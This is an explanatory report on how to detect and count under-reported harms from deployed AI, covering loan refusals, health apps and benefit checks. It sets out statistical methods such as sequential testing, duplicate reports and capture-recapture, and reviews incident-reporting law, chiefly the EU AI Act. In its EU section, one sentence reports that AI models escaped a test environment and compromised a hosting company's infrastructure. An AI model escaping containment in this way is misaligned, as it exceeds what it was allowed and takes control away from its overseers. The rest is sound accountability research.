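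Their other example is closer to Akinyi's. They took real 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders and simulated who would complain. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio, and they defined 115 groups by sex, race and age. The table shows average results for the betting test, with ranges covering three assumptions about which refused applicants complain.

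| β | Complaints before the first alarm | True relative harm of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 403 to 638 | 1.65 to 1.70 |
| 1.4 | 718 to 1,542 | 1.68 to 1.77 |
| 1.6 | 1,688 to 4,157 | 1.71 to 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 4,629 to 16,425 | 1.76 to 1.98 |

The test correctly identified groups that had suffered more, but it needed hundreds of complaints to do so and thousands to support a stronger claim. A helpline with 40 complaints about a lender would probably wait years for the test to raise an alarm.

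The mortgage results also show how much the estimate of harm depends on b. When every refused applicant complained, including those with too much debt, one group sent 2.3 times the average number of reports per harm (b = 2.3). An alarm at β = 1.8 then guarantees only that relative harm is at least 0.78, so the group could be better off than average. The flagged groups had suffered more harm, but the researchers knew this only because they had the complete loan records.

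A generous b protects against groups that complain a lot. Nothing in the test protects groups that complain very little. Suppose people who share a phone suffer twice the average harm but send a quarter of the average number of reports per harm. Their over-representation is

2 × 0.25 = 0.5

Phone-sharers are 20% of applicants but 10% of complainants. Since the test looks for groups above their population share, it will never flag them. More complaints make the problem worse, because each month they strengthen the evidence that phone-sharers are not over-represented. An analyst could easily conclude that the model treats them favorably.

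This is a serious weakness for the people least likely to complain, but the analyst can partly correct for it with the same arithmetic. The analyst could also list the groups that are clearly under-represented and have interviewers call a random sample of each. If 2.5% of the harmed phone-sharers they find had complained, compared with 10% of all harmed applicants, relative reporting is 0.25. Dividing 0.5 by 0.25 gives the true relative harm of 2. The interviewers would need to find several hundred harmed people for a reliable answer, so this correction costs far more than the test.

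There have been few opportunities so far to try the test on live complaints about AI. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that a nonprofit, for example, could collect complaints from all of one bank's loan applicants, but they know of no public system of this kind for AI in mainstream use.

### Learning from repeat reports

Cities often receive several reports of the same fallen tree. Liu and colleagues use the later reports to estimate how long the first one took to arrive after the tree fell. If a second and third neighbour report the tree within days of the first report, the first neighbour probably didn't wait months to report it.

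For each problem i, the analyst starts a clock at the first report and stops it when an inspector or a repair crew deals with the problem, or after a fixed period. The reporting rate λ is then

λ = ΣMᵢ / Σ(eᵢ − sᵢ)

where Mᵢ is the number of further reports, sᵢ is the time of the first report and eᵢ is the time the clock stops. The first report doesn't count towards Mᵢ, because a problem enters the data only if it has one.

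For example, an analyst might watch three fallen trees for 10, 20 and 30 days and count three further reports in total. The rate is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05 reports a day, so the first report of a fallen tree takes 20 days on average. The analyst can also use this rate to estimate how many fallen trees the city never hears about. If nobody clears a tree for 30 days, the chance that nobody reports it in that time is e^(−0.05 × 30), or about 22%.

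The formula holds if people report independently and at a steady rate. Reports are not independent when neighbours agree that one of them will call, or when one resident calls five times. New York's parks department gave the researchers anonymised caller details so that they could remove repeat calls by the same person.

They applied a more elaborate version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. The estimated delay before someone first reported a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to pavements or sewers, which is harder to notice, the delay was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as residents of others. Reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had high incomes. Counting problems per tree would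 not have revealed these differences, because neighbourhoods with faster reporting had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded problems per tree.

In Chicago, the researchers analysed more than 900,000 requests about roads and water. Residents again reported urgent problems fastest, and open fire hydrants fastest of all. Reporting speed again varied widely between neighbourhoods. In both cities, reporting was slower where more residents were Black, but some other social patterns differed between the cities.

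Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, gave the researchers an unusual chance to check their predictions because they knew roughly when the trees had come down. When they sorted the damaged trees into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between predicted and real delays was 0.88. For individual trees it was only 0.20. The method therefore works well for comparing kinds of problems and places, but is poor at estimating how long a particular tree has been lying there.

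Many problems get no second report for reasons unrelated to reluctance. Officials may have marked the tree as already reported, or the request may have been personal. About two-thirds of the problems in the main New York model were of this kind, and their lack of duplicates is not evidence of how quickly people report.

Most harms from AI resemble personal requests because bystanders don't see them. Akinyi's refusal arrived on one phone, so no passer-by could file a second report. Liu and colleagues say their method doesn't easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in a flat, but they suggest it might work for software bugs, because many users can run into the same bug separately.

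AI harms could fit the method if investigators define the incident as the fault instead of the injury. For example, version 4.1 of an invented health app might recommend rest when a pregnant woman has a bad headache and swollen feet. If one patient, Halima, has a seizure, that injury is a single event, but the same fault can affect hundreds of women, and each of their health workers is a separate witness to it.

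| Language | Known faults | Days watched, all faults together | Further reports | Reports per day | Chance that a 60-day fault gets no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 12 | 600 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.2% |
| Dholuo | 5 | 200 | 2 | 0.01 | 55% |

The lower number of known faults in Dholuo than in Swahili may reflect less reporting. If faults typically last 60 days before an update removes them, health workers would report nearly every fault in Swahili but fewer than half of those in Dholuo. The five known faults in Dholuo would then suggest about 11 in all. With only two further reports, the true total could be anywhere from about 6 to about 70, so the investigators know that the app needs attention in Dholuo but not how many faults it has.

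To count duplicate reports, someone has to recognise when two stories describe the same fault. A language model that merges different faults will count duplicates that don't exist. A fault that reaches 1,000 people a day will also collect reports faster than one that reaches 50, even if both groups are equally willing to report it. Investigators would therefore need usage figures for each language before they attributed a difference in reporting rates to reluctance. If a paralegal collects ten accounts in one village and submits them together, they are closer to one independent report than to ten.

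### Using the overlap between two lists

Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest by tagging some, releasing them, and counting how many tagged animals turn up in a second catch. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that lists of names can replace the two catches, because a name on both lists is like a tagged animal caught again.

Say a helpline has a list of 60 people whom a benefits formula wrongly cut off, a group of paralegals has a list of 90, and 18 people are on both. The helpline has found 18 of the paralegals' 90 cases, or 20%. If it found 20% of all cases, its 60 people are a fifth of the total:

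N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (60 × 90) / 18 = 300

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of people on both. Together the lists name 132 different people, so about 168 are on neither. The small overlap makes this estimate imprecise, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 200 to 390.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* used this approach to find unrecorded deaths by comparing official records with church records. It merged its two official sources into one list because they depended heavily on each other.

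The calculation works only if both lists cover the same place and period and staff can match names correctly. If different spellings hide 6 of the 18 matches, the estimate rises to 450. Leaving names out of records protects complainants but makes matching harder. Being on one list must also not make a person more or less likely to be on the other, which is the hardest condition to meet.

Suppose there are really 300 affected people. Of these, 100 live near the town and know a shopkeeper who tells people about both the helpline and the paralegals. The other 200 live far away and know nobody who does this.

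| | True cases | On the helpline's list | On the paralegals' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the town | 100 | 50 | 70 | 35 |
| Far away | 200 | 10 | 20 | 1 |
| Total | 300 | 60 | 90 | 36 |

The lists are as long as before, but the overlap has doubled to 36, and the estimate is now

(60 × 90) / 36 = 150

The estimate misses half of the cases, nearly all of them far from town. The lists name 114 different people, which is 76% of the estimated 150 cases but only 38% of the actual 300. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* points out that severity can also make reporting look more complete than it is, because doctors are more likely to notify severe cases.

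Estimating each area separately solves the problem in this example, because (50 × 70) / 35 is 100 and (10 × 20) / 1 is 200. But the second estimate depends on the one person from far away who is on both lists. If two people from that area had happened to be on both, the estimate would be 100, and if nobody had, the formula would divide by zero. Analysts also have to know how to group people, and they may have no record of who talks to the shopkeeper.

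A third list helps because it lets analysts model how pairs of lists depend on each other. In *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan*, three rounds of contact made eight such models possible. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, strongly recommends using at least three sources but found only one study that did. A third list does not solve the problem of people who have no chance of being on any list.

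The overlap between two lists also doesn't help estimate how many cases both missed if one list is a copy of the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) dropped a planned estimate of how many aviation accidents its sources had missed because it had already imported the lists meant for comparison. The two main AI incident collections, the AIID and the OECD's monitor, would pose a similar problem. Mengesha and colleagues think they draw on largely the same news sources, so much of their overlap would show only that both had picked up the same articles. Helpline and hospital records would be a better pair, provided the hospital doesn't refer its patients to the helpline.

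### Asking a precise question and declining to answer it

Two analysts can also disagree because they are counting different things. One might count every refused loan, while the other counts only refusals that led a stall to close. Mengesha and colleagues try to prevent this with a standard question form called SORT, which specifies the subject at risk (S), the opportunity for harm (O), the risk event (R) and the timeframe (T). The question reads "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?"

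For Akinyi's lender, the question might be: among applicants who share a phone (S) and whom the new model scored (O), how many did the lender refuse each quarter (T) although they had repaid every earlier loan (R)? S and O define the exposure and R defines the harm, so the analyst has to estimate both.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer to base each estimate on an authoritative count, then on a combination of partial sources, then on a range from experts. The analyst should abstain from giving an estimate if the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom, or if the experts can't agree. When comparing two periods in an incident database, the analyst should not infer a trend if either period has fewer than three incidents that fully match the question.

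Mengesha and colleagues could estimate a trend for self-driving cars in the United States because companies must report crashes to a federal agency. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. They gave no trend for wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match because the figures for arrests and searches were four orders of magnitude apart. Campaigners had documented about two cases a year, while the best available figure for use was 60,000 searches by federal agencies over several years, even though state and local police do most of this work.

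Their study of chatbots and self-harm was less conclusive because the AIID had too few matching incidents for 2024 to support a trend, and the estimates based on OpenAI's figures were uncertain. The researchers estimated a 59% probability that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 32% probability that the data allow no classification.

The hundredfold limit is generous enough to let an analyst publish an estimate that the lender wrongly refused between 50 and 4,000 people, though a regulator could hardly plan compensation with that range. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are safer than totals, because a steady bias cancels out when two periods are compared. If 2% of wronged applicants complain in both quarters, a rise from 20 complaints to 40 means harm has doubled. But this method fails where people are trying to improve reporting. If a free phone line in Dholuo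 opened between the two quarters, complaints could double while harm stayed the same.

An analyst who declines to estimate a harm can still name the missing figure, such as the number of applicants who share a phone, and say who holds it. The lack of an estimate doesn't mean the harm is small. Which method to use depends on what investigators already have.

| What investigators have | Method that fits | What it can give them |
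|---|---|---|
| Complaints about many similar systems, but no exposure figures | Disproportionality | A complaint that is unusually common for one system |
| Hundreds of complaints about one system, and the make-up of everyone exposed | Sequential test | Groups that are over-represented, and a minimum for their relative harm if b is credible |
| Dated reports in which several people describe the same fault | Duplicate reports | How quickly people report different kinds of fault, and roughly how many faults go unreported |
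| Two or, better, three lists from separate sources, with names that staff can match | Capture-recapture | The total number of cases, probably too low |
| A handful of complaints from one channel | None of these | A reason to follow up exposed people or to request the operator's log |

The helpline with 40 complaints about Akinyi's lender can use only the first method. The helpline can show that refusals of reliable borrowers are unusually common among the complaints and ask the lender to explain. To learn how many people the lender wrongly refused, the helpline would need the lender's decision log.

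## Who has to collect reports and act on them

The helpline can ask Akinyi's lender for its decision log, but Kenya has no binding AI law requiring the lender to hand it over or to check its own decisions for wrongful refusals. Few other countries have such a law. The European Union (EU) has gone furthest, so its AI Act is the best guide to what legal duties can and can't achieve.

### What the EU requires

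The EU AI Act gives most of the work to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that scores loan applicants or decides who gets public benefits. Under Article 72, providers must monitor these systems after release according to a written plan. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify how to analyse the monitoring data. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe.

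The rules on reporting are in the European Union's *Article 73*. A provider must tell the national authorities about a serious incident within:

- 2 days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or if a breach of EU law is widespread;
- 10 days if somebody has died;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, and for breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

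These periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. A provider therefore can't miss a deadline for a harm it never hears about, and a company with a poor complaint channel will have less to report than one with a good channel. Only the monitoring duty in Article 72 prompts providers to look for harms themselves.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. But Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish the reports.

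Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is not yet clear which systems it covers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, kept the dates of Articles 72 and 73 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply to loan and benefit systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Before the amendments passed, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted incident reporting among the delayed rules.

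Systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same, so a benefits formula that a ministry introduced this year could run for almost four years before it has to comply. Enforcement is also behind schedule. Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that will oversee the Act.

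Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU's own regulator, without undue delay. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI informed the AI Office, and argues that the Act covered this case but may not cover future ones. Unlike the closure of Akinyi's stall, a break-in like this leaves evidence on a company's computers.

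### Harm outside Europe from the same product

Suppose a Portuguese company sells the same scoring model to a bank in Lisbon and to Akinyi's lender. If the model discriminates against an ethnic minority in 2028, the company may have to report it if it happens in Lisbon, but probably not if it happens in Kenya. Article 73 requires the report to go to the member state "where that incident occurred", and Kenya isn't in the EU. Also, discrimination counts as a serious incident only if it breaches obligations under EU law, which doesn't normally govern a Kenyan loan.

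A possible exception is the group of providers that, since the amendments, report to the AI Office instead of national authorities. These are mainly providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model or run one as part of a very large online platform. They must report "any serious incidents", and the rule doesn't specify where the incident must occur. A lawyer could argue that it covers a death in Kisumu, but the Act is unclear on this.

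The Portuguese company would still be wise to use Kenyan evidence in its own monitoring, because if the model marks down people who share phones in Kenya, it may do so in Lisbon too. Article 85 of the Act lets any person complain about a suspected breach and doesn't require them to live in the EU, so a Kenyan helpline could try to alert a European authority. None of this helps with a system that a government builds and uses only at home, such as Kenya's health-insurance test.

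### Twenty jurisdictions and two different counts

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, bills, guidelines and strategies up to 30 July 2026 in the EU and nineteen countries that don't host a developer of the most advanced models. Eight countries did not require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had no such requirement of their own, but EU law applies there directly.

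Schwab and colleagues checked whether reporting duties specified a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 provisions they found, 19 set no consequence. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence. Two are from the EU, and the third requires Brazil's judiciary to report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours.

Mengesha and colleagues write that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and, from 2027, New York require AI-specific incident reporting, and that no other jurisdiction encourages it. This seems to conflict with the other study's findings because the two studies counted different things.

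| | Mengesha and colleagues | Schwab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | The world, including US states | Twenty jurisdictions, without the United States and China |
| What counts | Reporting rules made specifically for AI | Also recommendations, bills, planned channels, and rules for cyberattacks or financial incidents that extend to AI |
| Result | Three places with a mandate | Ten places with at least one provision of their own |

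Schwab and colleagues agree with Mengesha and colleagues on the main point, having found no binding duty for providers to report that was already in force outside the EU. But Mengesha and colleagues seem to have gone too far in ruling out everything else. Brazil's judiciary has a narrow mandate, and South Korea's financial regulator asks firms to report AI incidents immediately.

The American laws are too narrow to help people like Akinyi. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers must report in California, such as a model theft that leads to injury or a loss of control that kills somebody. New York adopted the same definition. Schwab and colleagues' study covers only general-purpose AI, so a country could have every provision they looked for and still not require anyone to report errors in a benefits formula.

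Several countries extend an existing reporting channel to AI. India uses its system for reporting cyberattacks, and Israel uses its system for reporting suspicious financial transactions. This is quick because the regulator already knows the firms and has power over them. Kenya's central bank licenses digital lenders, so it could ask them for refusal rates without waiting for an AI law. But an existing channel usually still covers only the kinds of events it was set up for. If a model wrongly refuses 200 people but doesn't leak data or crash, the firm has no cyber incident to report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by explicitly telling firms to report suspicions involving deepfakes.

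All the duties in the study also require a single organisation to report on what it controls. Suppose five health apps use the same model, and each has two patients whom the model wrongly told to rest. Ten cases would look like a pattern, but each company sees only two. Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty jurisdictions and found no body responsible for combining such reports. Some financial regulators already make firms combine incidents to look for a common cause.

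### India's planned database and the OECD's form

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) explains that India's existing rules miss some AI failures because they focus on cyberattacks and data breaches. An AI spam filter can block legitimate calls without causing either, and the people affected may never learn that anyone called. Agarwal, who works in the government's telecommunications department, and Nene recommend requiring companies to report serious AI failures to an existing agency, which would manage the data.

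India's national AI guidelines of November 2025 take a softer approach, proposing a national incident database and promising that reporting to it won't lead to penalties. At the end of July 2026 the database was still a proposal, according to Schwab and colleagues. The guidelines also encourage companies to offer a grievance channel and resolve complaints within a reasonable time. A committee of India's central bank recommended similar tolerance for financial firms that disclose problems early.

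Removing penalties makes sense, because Ugandan clinicians left doses out of drug reports to hide their mistakes. But it doesn't give a company a reason to report a fault that nobody else would find. India could protect firms that report promptly and punish those that knowingly conceal a fault. It could also send complaints from the grievance channels to the database, with names removed, so that the database doesn't depend entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

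If every country designs its own form, analysts will struggle to combine the answers. To prevent this, the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as an intended global benchmark. The European Commission (2025) sought to follow the framework wherever possible in its draft guidance on Article 73. It published the draft in September 2025, although the Act required the final guidance by August.

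The framework standardises records but doesn't require anyone to make them. It also leaves out a dangerous AI answer that a nurse caught before it did harm, because the OECD counts only actual harm as an incident. Few complainants could supply all 29 pieces of information in the framework, but a paralegal could record the basic facts and leave the rest to the operator and investigators.

### Proposals for African institutions

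Kenya's 2025 AI strategy commits the government to creating a reporting channel, and a bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. In July 2026 the channel didn't exist and the bill was still in committee.

The 2025 paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes an AI safety institute for the whole continent, alongside its early-warning system. A regional body could find faults that no single country would notice. If a lending app causes two complaints in each of fifteen countries, a regional analyst would have thirty complaints, while a national analyst who waits for three before investigating would never look into it. Countries could also share the cost of statisticians, and so avoid ending up like drug-safety centres that collect reports but seldom analyse them.

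A regional body would depend on someone in each country to take complaints in local languages. It might also lack the power to demand a lender's logs. A pilot in three or four countries that already have helplines would probably detect more harms than a new headquarters.

### Courts and ombudsmen as detectors

South Africa has no duty to report AI incidents, but a court case exposed faults in its automated checks on social grants. In 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with little or no income. People had to apply online, and every month the grants agency compared each applicant's details with government databases and bank records. It refused anyone who seemed to have received more than 624 rand (about $35) that month. Whether such checks count as AI depends on the definition, but refused applicants had the same trouble as Akinyi finding out what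 had gone wrong.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, took the government to court. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that online-only applications unlawfully excluded people. It found that the checks relied on unreliable databases and treated almost any money entering an account as income, even a loan or a gift. The court also ruled that it was unlawful to prevent people from submitting new evidence when they appealed. The government sought leave to appeal, which normally suspends such an order.

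Unlike a helpline, a court can detect harm by making an agency explain its system under oath. It can also strike down a rule for everyone, including people who never complained, without knowing how many people the rule has harmed. India's Supreme Court went further and ordered Telangana to check cancelled food cards in person.

But courts hear only the cases that somebody brings. The South African ruling came more than four years after the grant began, and required two organisations with lawyers. An ombudsman is usually cheaper and quicker, and can sometimes get documents that let others detect harm, as Kenya's did for the journalists who rebuilt the health-insurance test. Governments could make both more useful by sending every ruling on an automated system to whoever keeps the incident database.

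### Who should carry the duty?

Sidhu and colleagues found that laws and standards usually make the organisations that build or use an AI system responsible for monitoring it. Each group that could do the monitoring has an advantage the others lack, but also a reason to do it badly.

| Who | What it is well placed to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | See every version and correct a fault for all customers | It rarely knows what happened to people afterwards, and bad news costs it sales |
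| Agency or company that uses the system | Contact the people whose cases it decided | It may have bought the system to save money, and people who depend on it may be afraid to answer |
| Donor | Make follow-up and access to logs a condition of funding | It wants its projects to succeed, and may leave when the grant ends |
| Independent body | Combine reports about many systems | It may have no power to demand the logs it needs |

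Developers can automate much of their monitoring, but automation has gaps even for technical faults. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Harms spread thinly over many people may be detected only if those people report them.

Organisations that monitor themselves have a conflict of interest, and governments have done little about it. Schwab and colleagues found 127 provisions that prohibit some use, capability or outcome of AI. More than half don't specify who should detect a breach. Of those that address detection, over half rely on the regulated organisation to monitor itself, and only 14% name somebody else.

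An independent body avoids this conflict but can easily end up powerless. The twenty jurisdictions have created or proposed 31 bodies specifically for AI, but only four have enforcement powers, including the commissioner proposed in Kenya's bill. Abraham and colleagues suggest that governments support independent incident databases, which could check companies' reports and fill gaps in neglected areas such as farming.

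Cost is a weaker objection to reporting than to active follow-up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that reporting costs companies relatively little because they pay only when something goes wrong, and regulators can ask for less paperwork when the harm is minor. Active follow-up costs money even if nobody is harmed. Two ten-minute calls to each of 3,000 people would take 1,000 hours and cost $10,000 at an invented rate of $10 an hour. That is one cent per user for an app with a million users but a dollar per user for an app with 10,000, because a small operator needs almost as many calls as a large one.

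A levy based on the number of users would spread this cost more fairly and let an independent body make the follow-up calls. Operators would keep the logs and hand over contact details under supervision. When one customer finds a fault, the developer would have to warn all its customers, in every country. Where no law requires any of this, a donor can write it into the grant agreement, though somebody else should pay for follow-up after the project ends.

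### Why reports stop when nobody answers

Even a well-designed duty to receive reports will fail if people stop sending them. Suppose a paralegal will write a report only if she thinks it has at least a 1 in 4 chance of changing something. She has no experience to go on, so she starts at 1 in 2 and updates her estimate with a standard rule:

estimated chance = (successes + 1) / (reports sent + 2)

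After one report without a response, her estimate is 1 in 3. After two it is 1 in 4, and after three it is 1 in 5, so she stops. If one of her first three reports had led to a change, she would have sent seven before giving up, even if all the others failed.

A person who stops filing reports also stops learning whether reports get results. If the office hired new staff and started solving half of all cases, she would never find out. Meanwhile, the office receives fewer reports and may conclude that the problem is going away.

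The evidence that people stop reporting when they hear nothing back comes mostly from their own accounts, such as that of a Ugandan clinician who quit for this reason. Some would have stopped anyway because they were busy. Getting no response also hurts intermediaries, since neighbours who gave a paralegal their stories will blame her when nothing happens.

An office can respond to a report before it has solved the problem, for example by texting the paralegal that eleven other borrowers have reported the same thing and that it has asked the lender for its records. It should also publish how many reports it received, how many it investigated and what changed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges national reporting systems partly by whether officials have published records of how they received or handled specific AI incidents since 2024. A government can meet the other criteria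 largely by passing a law and setting up a reporting channel, but it can meet this one only if someone has read a report and acted on it.
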